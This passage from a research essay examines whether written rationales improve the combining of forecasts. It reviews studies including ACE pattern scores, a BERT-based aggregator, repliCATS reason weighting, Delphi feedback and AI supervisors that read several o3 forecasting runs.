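Selecting by forecaster helped, most clearly when the selection used past accuracy or the forecaster's pattern score. The older methods' score for forecasters also helped in several conditions. Selecting by the score of the single rationale hardly helped, especially with the median, although this score had been the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy. When the team changed the rules on which forecasters were eligible, selecting by this score produced a statistically significant gain in some conditions but not in others. This is weak evidence, because the main analysis alone makes 24 comparisons with the full pool, and about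 one would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

The median explains much of this result. Suppose five forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.90, and it doesn't happen. A perfect reader would spot that the rationale for 0.90 is bad and drop that forecast.

| Forecasts used | Mean | Brier score of mean | Median | Brier score of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.32 | 0.102 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
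| Without the 0.90 | 0.175 | 0.031 | 0.175 | 0.031 |

Dropping the bad forecast improves the mean's score by 0.072 but the median's by only 0.009, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the 0.90 was. It would have been the same if that forecaster had said 0.30. The score of a single rationale mainly identifies bad forecasts, and many of those are outliers, so using it mostly repeats what the median already does. To improve on the median, a reader would have to rank the reasonable forecasts correctly, and the score helps little with that.

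Selection also leaves fewer forecasts to average, so less of their error cancels. If forecasters' errors were independent and equally large, the mean of ten forecasts would typically miss by 73% more than the mean of thirty. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, it would miss by only about 5% more.

The improvement from forecasters' pattern scores is encouraging, but it doesn't come purely from reading the rationales. The model behind those scores also used the number of questions each person answered, and active forecasters tend to be more accurate. The scores averaged each person's rationales over the whole current season, including ones written after the forecast in question, which an overseer working in real time wouldn't have. Fitting the weights requires past outcomes, and when those are available, past accuracy is a simpler way to choose among forecasters who have a record.

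This method scores each rationale separately, so it can't detect when two forecasters relied on the same poll or when two facts matter only in combination. If it fails to beat the median, reading the rationales together could still improve the forecast.

### What human readers rewarded

In the fourth ACE season, forecasters on a parallel platform read some of the rationales as "tips" and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. The rating scale referred to the project's training checklist, which includes comparison classes, the search for evidence and key political players. The raters had already made forecasts on the same questions, and they saw each rationale without its probability. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

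A rationale's average rating had a correlation of .07 with the accuracy of its forecast. The pattern score, with weights fitted on the first three seasons only, had a correlation of .23 on the same rationales. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the correlations were .40 for ratings and .50 for pattern scores, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. The gap was wider, at .26 and .42, among all 409 forecasters with at least one rated rationale.

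Raters mostly rewarded length, which was almost unrelated to accuracy. The square root of the word count correlated with the average rating at .62 but with accuracy at −.03. In the full set of 55,463 forecasts, its correlation with accuracy was between −.01 and .01.

Across forecasters, rationale length correlated with accuracy at .24, and Zong and colleagues also found that better forecasters wrote more. This may be because people who habitually write more put in more effort. But a longer rationale doesn't make a particular forecast more likely to be right, and raters were judging individual rationales.

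Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the weak result. Two raters' scores for the same rationales correlated at only 0.33 on average, but each rationale received about eleven ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average, gives 11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33), or about 0.84. The average ratings were therefore fairly reliable, but they mostly measured something other than accuracy.

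Raters tended to prefer factual, concrete rationales to vague or gut-based ones, and these preferences did favor more accurate forecasts. But raters misjudged how much each feature mattered. When the team fitted one regression to the ratings and another to accuracy, using the fifty patterns and length as predictors in both, the two sets of weights correlated at only .06. Length had the largest weight in the ratings model. Extreme Confidence had the largest weight in the accuracy model, where it predicted lower accuracy, but almost none in the ratings model.

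The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human raters. Earlier outcomes determined the weights in the pattern score, while the raters followed a checklist and never learned which of their preferences predicted accuracy. GPT-4o also received the probability, which the raters didn't see.

An earlier analysis of the tips, *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017), comes closer to testing whether rationales make their readers more accurate. After rating a tip, readers could revise their own forecasts, and the study recorded how often each tip led to a revision and whether the revisions were improvements. Highly rated tips led to more revisions, with a correlation of .45, but ratings were almost unrelated to whether the revisions helped (.01). The tips that led to the most revisions were hardly more helpful than the rest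 (.06). Length predicted ratings at .59, revisions at .24 and improvement at .02.

Improvement is a noisy measure, since many tips led to only one revision, and noise alone would push those last correlations towards zero. But the text did contain some information about which tips would help, and readers' ratings didn't reflect it. Schwartz and colleagues trained a model on the words, grammar and topics of the tips, and its predictions correlated with improvement at .21 on a test set of tips with more than three revisions each.

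A newer dataset gives a more favourable picture of human readers. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave a median and two quartiles for quantities in 24 questions that resolved in the summer of 2025. They could then rate other participants' rationales by how helpful they were for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, the average helpfulness rating correlated with accuracy at .19, and the pattern score, using weights from ACE without refitting, correlated at .16. Across forecasters, the pattern score had the higher correlation, at .46 compared with .33 for ratings.

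The raters, the rating question and the type of forecast all differed from ACE, so it isn't clear why people did better. Asking about helpfulness may work better than asking about adherence to a checklist. Length still had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at .53. The rationales covered only 24 questions, so I would not be surprised by a difference of .03 in either direction on another set of questions. But the result does rule out a general claim that models read rationales better than people.

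The 2025 questions also show that the correlations don't depend much on GPT-4o having seen the outcomes in training. Its training data end in October 2023, so they may include the outcomes of the ACE questions, which could have affected its scores. They can't include the outcomes from 2025, and the correlations fell only slightly, from .19 to .16 for forecasts and from .51 to .46 for forecasters.

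### The probability inside the pattern score

An overseer who already has the probabilities wants to know what the text adds to them. The pattern score doesn't measure this directly, because GPT-4o received the probability along with the text. Some patterns refer to the probability, including Forecast and Rationale Align, which has the largest positive weight in both models and requires the scorer to compare the uncertainty in the text with the forecast. A scorer might also be more likely to find Extreme Confidence in a mild sentence if it comes with a forecast of 98%.

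A forecast's probability alone can predict its accuracy relative to the crowd. If the crowd's median c is the true probability of the event, a forecast of p has an expected relative accuracy of −(p − c)². When c is 0.2, a forecast of 0.25 scores 0.0025 worse than the crowd on average and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.49 worse, whatever the rationales contain. GPT-4o didn't receive the crowd's median, but it could have roughly estimated it from the question and given worse scores to forecasts far from that estimate.

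An overseer can learn a lot about forecasters without any text, because measures that use only numbers predict accuracy well in practice. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews many of these measures. In one study of 175 forecasters, a person's average distance from the consensus correlated with their Brier score at .66 on the same questions and at .44 on different ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the pattern score's .51 because the samples and accuracy measures differ.

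*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* reports no analysis that holds the forecast fixed, even in its appendices. The team tried six variations of the prompt, such as shuffling the patterns or changing the answer format, but none withheld the probability. They compared the pattern score with past accuracy, updating and word count, but not with the forecast's distance from the crowd or its closeness to 0 or 1.

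The indirect evidence is mixed. In ACE, the two measures that didn't use the probability correlated only weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts (.06 for the older text methods and .07 for the human raters), as expected if much of the pattern score's .19 came from the probability. But word counts are crude and length distracted the raters, so better reading of the text could also explain the gap. The same two measures correlated at about .4 with the accuracy of individual forecasters, so writing does contain information about who forecasts well, even without the probabilities.

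A randomised experiment within ACE shows that the pattern scores respond to how people reason in writing. New forecasters who received training in probability scored higher than untrained ones on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and the use of facts, which is roughly what the training taught. However, four of those patterns have no weight in either model and the fifth has almost none. The trained forecasters in this sample were no more accurate than the untrained ones.

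The patterns that compare a rationale's text with its numerical forecast are less dependable. When GPT-4o scored a sample of 500 rationales one pattern at a time, it found clear evidence of "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" in 497. It found nowhere near that many when the prompt included all sixty patterns, so these scores depend too heavily on what else is in the prompt to be good support for claims about reasoning.

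Researchers could measure what the text adds to a forecast by having a model rescore the rationales without the probabilities, then comparing only rationales that came with similar forecasts. To measure what the text adds to a whole panel's numbers, they would also need to compare forecasts made when the crowd's median was similar. The rescoring would cost about $400 at the price the team paid.

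## Weighting forecasts by their written justifications

Keeping only the forecasts with the best-scoring rationales is blunt, because each forecast counts either fully or not at all. A model can instead take all the forecasts and rationales as input and learn from past questions how much each should affect the combined answer. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021) trained such a model in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*.

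The dataset contains all 441 yes-or-no questions on Good Judgment Open, with 96,664 forecasts and the rationale for each. Half the rationales have 23 words or fewer. For each day a question was open, the model had to answer yes or no from the question and the forecasts, without the forecasters' identities. In one version it received only that day's forecasts, and in the other it received each person's latest forecast from the previous ten days (the "active" forecasts).

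Kotamraju and Blanco compared the model with two rules that ignore the text. A majority vote counts how many forecasters think yes is more likely than no, while a weighted vote also accounts for their confidence. If three people forecast 99%, 45% and 45%, the majority vote gives no, but the weighted vote gives yes, as would their mean forecast of 63%.

### From many rationales to one answer

The model is a neural network that works in five steps:

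1. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts the question into numbers, and a further layer reduces these to 256.
2. BERT and a similar layer do the same for each rationale.
3. The network joins four things into one record per forecast: the probability, a marker for whether the forecast is from that day, the 256 numbers for the rationale and the 256 for the question.
4. An LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time, goes through the records and updates a running summary after each.
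5. A final unit turns the last summary into a number between 0 and 1, which decides the answer.

No step gives a forecast an explicit weight. A forecast's influence depends on its own record and on the summary so far, so the network could in principle learn to discount a rationale that repeats an earlier one. Kotamraju and Blanco didn't test whether it did.

They held back 88 questions for testing, along with all the forecasts on them. Accuracy is the percentage of days on which a method gave the right answer:

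| Method | That day's forecasts | Active forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.89% | 77.27% |
| Weighted vote | 73.79% | 77.97% |
| Network, probabilities only | 77.96% | 78.81% |
| Network, probabilities and question | 77.61% | 79.35% |
| Network, probabilities and rationales | 80.23% | 80.84% |
| Network, all three | 79.96% | 81.27% |

Running the same kind of network with and without the rationales shows how much the text contributes, which is about two percentage points of accuracy in both settings. With each day's forecasts, adding rationales raises accuracy from 77.96% to 80.23%. With active forecasts, adding both the rationales and the question raises it from 78.81% to 81.27%, and about half a point of that gain comes from the question alone.

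That is a small gain for a test on 88 questions. If each question counts equally, getting one more question right from start to finish adds 1.1 points, so the text's whole benefit equals about two questions. Kotamraju and Blanco report statistically significant gains, but they treat each day as a separate case, even though most active forecasts are the same from one day to the next. Their table and discussion are also inconsistent about whether the gain from adding rationales alone is significant.

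### Early days and hard questions

The results for active forecasts look different when split by how far each question was through its life:

| Method | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 72.04% | 72.17% | 78.53% | 88.22% |
| Network, probabilities only | 77.31% | 78.04% | 78.53% | 81.11% |
| Network, probabilities and rationales | 77.86% | 79.07% | 79.74% | 86.17% |
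| Network, all three | 78.71% | 79.81% | 81.56% | 84.67% |

Kotamraju and Blanco conclude that rationales help except in the last quarter. But in the first quarter, the network beats the weighted vote by more than five points without any text, and adding the rationales gains only about half a point more.

The network may have just learned that most events in such questions don't happen. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) used two sets of questions from the ACE tournament in which only 19% and 26% of the events happened, so always answering no would have been right 81% and 74% of the time. If Good Judgment Open is similar, a network could get close to 80% accuracy by nearly always answering no. The accuracy of the probabilities-only network fits this explanation, since it rises by only four points over a question's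 life while the weighted vote's rises by sixteen. Kotamraju and Blanco didn't include an always-no rule among their baselines.

In the last quarter of the time a question is open, the weighted vote beats every version of the network. Rationales add five points to the probabilities-only network, more than in any other quarter, but that network is seven points behind the vote without them. By then the crowd usually has good evidence, and the network has no input for how long the question has been open. An overseer might want to use the network early and the vote late, but often can't tell which quarter a question is in, because questions can close before their deadline. For example, a question about whether Italy would have a new prime minister before 1 September 2021 opened on 28 January and closed on 13 February, because the event had happened.

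Kotamraju and Blanco also sorted the questions by how often the voting rules got them wrong. On the hardest quarter, the weighted vote was right on 29.3% of days and the full network on 64.4%. Much of that difference comes from the sorting, since almost any other method, even a coin flip that is right 50% of the time, will look good on questions chosen because voting failed on them.

A fairer comparison is between the full network and the version that lacks only the rationales. On the hardest quarter of questions, the rationales raised accuracy from 58.7% to 64.4%. On the other three quarters, from easiest to hardest, they changed it by −0.4, +2.1 and +0.6 points. The text therefore helped most where the crowd was poor, but by about six points rather than thirty-five. The weighted vote beat all the networks in this comparison on the easier three quarters, although questions can be sorted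 this way only after their answers are known.

All these figures measure yes-or-no accuracy, which is coarser than a Brier score. If the event happens, moving a forecast from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one but improves the Brier score by only 0.02. Moving it from 0.55 to 0.95 improves the Brier score by 0.20 but leaves the accuracy unchanged. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which Kotamraju and Blanco could have scored as a probability, but they report only accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether the rationales produced better probabilities. BERT is far weaker than current models at following an argument, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a newer model could get from the same text.

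### What unreliable rationales had in common

Kotamraju and Blanco read 400 rationales by hand to see which ones misled the network. All were from days on which the full network was wrong. Half came with correct forecasts and half with wrong ones. The last column shows how often a forecast with each feature was wrong. Because of the even split, 50% would mean that the feature is uninformative.

| Feature of the rationale | Among wrong forecasts | Among correct forecasts | Wrong, given the feature |
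|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to earlier forecasts | 31.5% | 16.0% | 66% |
| Poor grammar or spelling, or not in English | 24.5% | 14.5% | 63% |
| No logical argument | 62.5% | 47.5% | 57% |
| Fewer than 20 words | 78.0% | 65.0% | 55% |
| Generic argument | 16.0% | 14.5% | 52% |

The strongest warning sign in a rationale is a reference to earlier forecasts, such as "Returning to initial forecast" or a remark that the crowd is at 98%. Someone who copies the crowd adds no new evidence, but a rule that uses only probabilities still counts their forecast in full.

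Brevity is a weak sign here, and in ACE the length of a rationale was almost unrelated to its forecast's accuracy. The difference between the two results may come from one-line remarks, because the ACE analysis left out texts of fewer than ten words, while about a quarter of the Good Judgment Open rationales are that short or barely longer. The 400 rationales are also an unusual sample, because they all come from days when the network failed.

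### Counting reasons

A much simpler method is to give more weight to people who offer more reasons. Hanea and colleagues tried this in repliCATS, a project in which people predict whether published findings in social science will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. It needs no training on past outcomes, only someone to count the reasons. The combined probability for a claim is

p = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

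where b is a person's best estimate and w is the number of distinct reasons that person gives for it. Suppose three people estimate 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and give one, two and five reasons. The plain mean is 0.57 and the weighted result is 0.44, so the verdict changes from "will replicate" to "won't".

A variant also rewards people for varying their reasons across claims. According to *ReasoningWAgg*, the documentation for the software that computes these weights, each reason counts for 1 minus the share of claims on which that person uses it. Someone who mentions sample size on 20 of 25 claims gets 0.2 for it each time, compared with 0.92 for someone who mentions it on only two.

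The test data came from a 2019 workshop in the Netherlands. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the workshop. Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, worked in groups of five. For each of 25 claims, they made a private estimate and typed their reasons. They then saw their group's estimates and reasons, discussed them in person and made a final estimate. Three analysts later sorted the reasons into 24 categories, such as effect size or the reputation of the field.

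Wilkinson and Gould (2026), in *Introducing {aggreCAT}*, give results for four ways of weighting the final estimates:

| Weight depends on | Brier score | AUC | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain mean) | 0.152 | 0.936 | 84% |
| Number of reasons | 0.154 | 0.891 | 84% |
| Score on a quiz about statistics and research | 0.148 | 0.942 | 84% |
| Narrowness of the person's uncertainty range | 0.137 | 0.929 | 84% |

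AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated has a higher combined probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Thirteen claims replicated and twelve didn't, giving 156 pairs. The plain mean ranked 146 of them correctly, and reason weighting ranked 139 correctly. With so few claims, these differences could easily be noise, but they don't support counting reasons. Hanea and colleagues compared 21 methods, and both versions of reason weighting did relatively badly on the Brier score.

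This result is surprising, because people who gave more reasons were more accurate in the same data. Wintle and colleagues found that the average number of reasons accounted for 17% of the variation in people's accuracy before discussion and 15% after it. Hanea and colleagues mention a similar correlation as a motive for weighting by reasons, so the method failed on the same data that had suggested it.

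One possible explanation is that the correlation concerns people and the weights concern single judgments. A thoughtful person may give many reasons on average without being more accurate on the particular claims where they give the most. (The pattern scores in ACE also said more about forecasters than about single forecasts.)

The count also doesn't reflect the content of the reasons. One participant was "swayed by how strong the effect is", while another thought a huge effect looked unrealistic. Both get the same credit for mentioning effect size, regardless of who was right. The analysts did not try to judge the quality of the reasons.

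The text was also incomplete, because participants could leave the boxes blank. For the main question, they did so 16% of the time in the first round and 40% in the second. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people who had just talked face to face didn't bother to type everything. Wilkinson and Gould add that many participants probably knew how some of the replications had turned out. Someone who remembers that a replication failed doesn't need to give several reasons, so the method may have given less weight to some of the best-informed estimates.

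Predictions for less familiar claims were less accurate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that repliCATS predictions had an AUC of 0.76 and were correct 68% of the time, measured against 37 later replications. The full dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, contains estimates and written reasons for 4,000 claims. It would allow a better test of weighting forecasts by their reasons, although the number of replications would still limit that test.

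### Showing the reasons to the panel

The repliCATS participants read each other's reasons before making their final estimates, so even the plain mean of those estimates may partly reflect the reasons. Their average Brier score improved by 0.03 after discussion. Of the 625 estimates, 254 got better, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. But participants saw the numbers and the reasons together and then talked, so the improvement could have come from the numbers, the reasons or the discussion.

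Experiments on the Delphi method come closer to separating them. RAND, an American research organisation, developed Delphi in the 1950s to consult experts without letting the loudest dominate. Over several rounds, panellists answer anonymously, receive feedback on the group's answers and revise their own. RAND's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) describes the feedback as usually consisting of statistical summaries, though written reasons became common later.

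Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, had groups forecast economic and political events, then forecast again after receiving no feedback, statistics on the group's forecasts, or other members' reasons. Accuracy improved in all three conditions. Some of the gain from any Delphi exercise may therefore come from reconsidering the forecast, and without a no-feedback group, researchers would wrongly credit that gain to the feedback.

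According to *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a summary of the Delphi literature, panellists who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than those in the other two conditions, but only they became more accurate when they did change. This is encouraging, but it covers only the people who chose to revise. Because fewer people revise when they see reasons, the panel as a whole may gain no more accuracy. The same summary mentions another experiment with a more direct comparison, in which feedback of the median, range and reasons led to more accurate results than feedback of the median and range alone.

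The wider literature is large but offers limited evidence about the effect of sharing reasons. In their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright count twelve studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate individuals' answers, two in which they did worse and two ties. But the studies didn't control the type of feedback well, so we can't tell from these results whether the reasons or the numbers in the feedback made the difference.

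In Delphi, unlike the other methods, each panellist reads the reasons and revises their forecast, and the organiser then combines the revised numbers. If one panellist falls for a bad argument, the others dilute the error, unless the argument persuades most of them. The drawback is that everyone has to read everything. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, gave 252 people between six and eighteen rationales on each of ten forecasting questions and found no general rise in reported workload as the number grew. Only people in the largest groups found a varied set of arguments more demanding than rewordings of the same few. The study measured workload and engagement, so it doesn't show whether people who can cope with eighteen rationales also weigh them well.

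## An AI supervisor reading ten AI forecasts

A language model can read ten rationales in seconds, so one model could do all the reading a Delphi panel requires. Alur and colleagues tested this while building the AIA Forecaster, their system of forecasting agents and a supervisor.

The study compared ways of combining forecasts on 498 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. OpenAI's o3 answered each question ten times. In each run, it chose its own searches, read the results, and wrote its reasoning and a probability. The runs used the same model, so they differed only by chance and in what the searches found.

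### Six ways to combine ten runs

The mean, the median and the trimmed mean use only the ten probabilities. The other three methods hand the forecasts to a supervisor:

- The pick-the-best supervisor reasons about the ten forecasts and has to return one of them unchanged.
- The read-and-write supervisor weighs all ten and writes a forecast of its own. This method comes from Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*.
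- The searching supervisor identifies where the ten runs disagree, searches for evidence to settle those points, and writes a new forecast. It also rates its confidence that the new forecast is a move in the right direction. If the rating is "high", the system uses the new forecast. If it is "medium" or "low", the system keeps the plain mean.

| Method | What it uses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
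| One run chosen at random | One probability | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| Trimmed mean | Ten probabilities | 0.1142 |
| Mean | Ten probabilities | 0.1140 |
| Median | Ten probabilities | 0.1138 |
| Pick-the-best supervisor | Ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Read-and-write supervisor | Ten forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Searching supervisor | Ten forecasts and new searches | 0.1125 |

The two supervisors that only read did worse than the mean. The one that used disagreement to direct new research did better.

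Picking one forecast loses the benefit of averaging. A supervisor would have to choose very well to make up for that, and this one scored about the same as picking a forecast at random.

The read-and-write supervisor has no such restriction, but it gave too much weight to outliers. Suppose nine runs give a bill a 0.2 chance of passing this month, while the tenth says 0.7 because it found an article about a scheduled vote. The mean is 0.25. A supervisor that only reads the rationales may find one specific article more convincing than nine vague rationales and say 0.5, which is better than the mean only if the bill's real chance is above 0.375. The article may be out of date, and the supervisor can't tell from the rationales alone. A supervisor with a search engine can check the parliament's calendar. If the vote is listed, a much higher forecast is reasonable, and if the search finds nothing,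 the supervisor can keep the mean.

On most questions, the supervisor has little disagreement to settle. The gain from averaging equals the variance of the forecasts, so the drop from about 0.119 to 0.114 implies that the forecasts were typically about seven percentage points from their mean.

### What the supervisors read

Alur and colleagues publish their prompts for rewording questions and for detecting leaked outcomes, but not their prompts for the supervisors. In their formula, the searching supervisor receives the ten written reasoning traces without the probabilities. But a trace can still contain its probability. One of their examples, written by o3, includes the reasons for lowering an initial estimate of 0.62 to 0.60.

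The other two supervisors are described only as receiving ten forecasts. In Halawi and colleagues' version of read-and-write, the model gets each forecast's reasoning and probability, so the three supervisors may have read different things. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also warns that reasoning traces may be unfaithful.

Even if the inputs were identical, the searching supervisor also had the advantages of extra searches and the option of keeping the mean. Search improved this system's score on the same benchmark substantially, from 0.1230 without any search to 0.1140 with the best search method. A supervisor that saw only the ten probabilities and ran a few more searches might have done as well as the one that read the traces. The confidence rule might also have improved the read-and-write supervisor's results by discarding its forecast in favor of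 the mean whenever it wasn't sure. Alur and colleagues tested neither variant, so we can't tell from their comparison how much the rationales contributed.

The rationales may still have helped by showing the supervisor what to look up. From ten probabilities alone, the supervisor could see that the runs disagreed, but not that one of them relied on a doubtful article. According to Alur and colleagues, the useful searches were often to find a base rate or check a factual claim that one of the runs had made.

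There is also some evidence that the searches found something new. On 3.8% of the questions, or about 19, the searching supervisor's forecast was more accurate than all ten runs. Because each outcome is 0 or 1, such a forecast must fall outside the range of the ten, on the correct side, and no average of them can do that. The read-and-write supervisor did this on 0.6% of the questions, or about three. Alur and colleagues don't report how often either supervisor's forecast fell outside the range on the wrong side.

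### A gain of 0.0015

The searching supervisor beat the mean by 0.0015 Brier points per question, or about 0.75 points in total over 498 questions. Replacing a forecast of 0.5 with a certain and correct one gains 0.25 points, so three such questions would account for the whole difference.

Alur and colleagues give p-values for the full system's results but not for the comparison of supervisors. The full system beat the median of expert human forecasters by 0.0034 on these questions, with a p-value of 0.15, so they call the two statistically indistinguishable. The gap between the supervisor and the mean is less than half as large, though it could be easier to detect because the two forecasts are identical on every question where the system kept the mean. Even so, if the system replaced the mean on 50 questions, and the change in score had a standard deviation of 0.1 across those questions,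 the standard error of the overall difference would be about 0.0014, nearly as large as the difference itself.

The score for a single run is another reason for caution. Alur and colleagues report it as 0.1182 when comparing the averages and 0.1199 when comparing the supervisors, although they describe it as the same baseline. The difference could come from a fresh random draw from the same runs or from a different batch of runs. The mean of ten runs is much more stable than a single run, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that the supervisor's gain is noise. But if the batches differed, the supervisors should be compared with the mean of their own batch, which Alur and colleagues don't report.

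Leaked outcomes could also have produced part of the gain. The test used questions about past events, and the system was supposed to find only articles from before the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed information from after that date, for example through a web page with a live share price. Removing every response that an AI judge had flagged for this changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But they ran this check without the step that reconciles the forecasts, so it doesn't cover the supervisor's own searches. A supervisor that found the outcome would be highly confident, and the system would then use its forecast. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would have had to happen on only a few questions to produce part of the gain.

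### Platt scaling

The final step of the AIA Forecaster is a correction that uses no text. Language models tend to hedge, giving 0.6 where 0.85 would be right, and Platt scaling counteracts this by moving forecasts away from 0.5. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, a forecast of p becomes

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

with a = √3, or about 1.73, a value they took from Neyman and Roughgarden's work on extremizing. A forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.81, 0.9 becomes 0.98, and 0.5 stays where it is.

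The correction helps only if the original forecasts are too cautious. If events with a forecast of 0.7 actually happen 80% of the time, moving the forecast to 0.81 improves the expected Brier score from 0.170 to 0.160. If they happen 70% of the time, the same change worsens the score from 0.210 to 0.223.

On the 498 questions, Platt scaling improved the plain mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This gain is more than four times the searching supervisor's, and Platt scaling doesn't require reading the rationales. When Alur and colleagues fitted the scaling on a different set of questions instead of using the fixed value, the score was 0.1104, still better than the supervisor's 0.1125.

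An overseer could use both the supervisor and the correction, as the full AIA Forecaster does. Its score on these questions is also 0.1076, so to four decimal places the supervisor added nothing to the corrected mean. Alur and colleagues say the supervisor makes the forecasts more accurate when combined with Platt scaling, but they don't report a score that shows this.

On their harder benchmark, the supervisor may even have made the forecasts slightly worse. Its 1,610 questions come from 322 prediction markets at five dates each. The full system scored 0.1258. In a separate comparison of base models, Alur and colleagues ran the same system without the supervisor, and it scored 0.1242 with o3. They don't discuss the difference, which is as small as the gain on ForecastBench and could just as easily be noise. Together, the two benchmarks give little reason to believe that the supervisor improved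 the final forecasts.

Platt scaling doesn't always help either. Halawi and colleagues found their system already well calibrated, and other standard corrections didn't improve it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports small gains from Platt scaling with Kimi K2.5 but no statistically clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An overseer would have to check a model's past forecasts to see whether it still hedges.

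### Other tests of models that read forecasts

Halawi and colleagues had already found that read-and-write didn't work. Their system produced six forecasts per question, three from GPT-4 and three from a version of GPT-4 that they had trained on successful forecasts. On 840 validation questions, a model that read all six rationales and probabilities scored 0.1691 (lower is better). That was worse than both the mean forecast, at 0.1656, and the average score of the six separate forecasts, at 0.1676. They chose a trimmed mean, which halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and scored 0.1649. This comparison was also small and came without uncertainty estimates, but in both this comparison and the later one, a model that only read the forecasts scored worse than their mean, with base models more than a year apart.

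Murphy tested a supervisor on ForecastBench in 2026. This final model received the raw reasoning from several runs, without their probabilities, and could search to resolve disagreements. It did worse than the simple mean. Murphy calls this result preliminary, gives no scores, and doesn't mention a confidence rule. If the supervisor always replaced the mean, its failure would suggest that much of the AIA Forecaster's benefit came from its rule for when to keep the mean.

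Murphy found written reasons more useful within a single run. After each search, the agent updated a summary with its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy measured accuracy on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 0.5 scores 50. The summary raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score from 70.2 to 73.2, but GPT-5.4's fell slightly. With Gemini, the typical spread between runs on prediction-market questions also shrank from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, which would leave a supervisor with even less disagreement to investigate.

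These supervisors mostly read several runs of the same model. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) compared a mixed panel of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with panels of three copies of one of those models, using 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The three models on each panel made separate forecasts, read each other's rationales and probabilities, and then forecast again. They also received background facts, either the same for all three or different for each. The table gives the Brier score of each panel's median forecast.

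| Panel | Background facts | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Three different models | Different | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

This is the most encouraging result for reading rationales, since the mixed panels improved by about 0.009, several times the searching supervisor's gain. It also fits the failures above, because copies of the same model may add little information to each other's forecasts. But the only significant p-value is slightly above 0.0125, the stricter threshold appropriate for four tests.

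The design can't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the numbers either. Each model saw both and also had a second chance to think, which was enough to improve human forecasts in the Delphi experiments even without feedback. Sharing numbers alone can also change a median. If three forecasts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and each model moves halfway towards their mean of 0.4, the median rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Schneider and Schramm could have isolated the effect of the rationales by adding a group that exchanged only probabilities.

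The background facts, taken from Metaculus comments, were meant to show whether models pool their evidence by reading each other. But the facts didn't significantly improve any model's forecasts in the first round, so the experiment couldn't test whether models can combine useful evidence spread among them, which is where rationales should help most.

### Better weights and better panels

Numerical aggregation has also improved, so the plain mean is no longer the only alternative to a supervisor. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one, using ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models in 16 overlapping groups. In each group, the study took the most accurate model as the target and tested every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all.

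Their most successful rule multiplies each forecast by a weight learned from past questions and adds the results, capping the total at 1. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so the rule can correct a general tendency to forecast too high as well as favour the better model. For example, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to 0.42, below their mean of 0.5.

With learned weights, 28.1% of the pairs matched or beat the strongest model in their group, compared with 6.2% with the simple mean. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, which is less impressive given that each group had about 70 pairs and the successful ones were known only from the test results. Adding more models hardly helped. At least one combination succeeded in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five.

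The choice of models matters too. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the available models. The best division beat giving all five to the strongest model. It used a model trained for forecasting, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, whose errors partly cancelled. The AIA Forecaster used o3 for all ten runs, so a mixed panel might have improved its mean forecast even before the supervisor read the individual forecasts.

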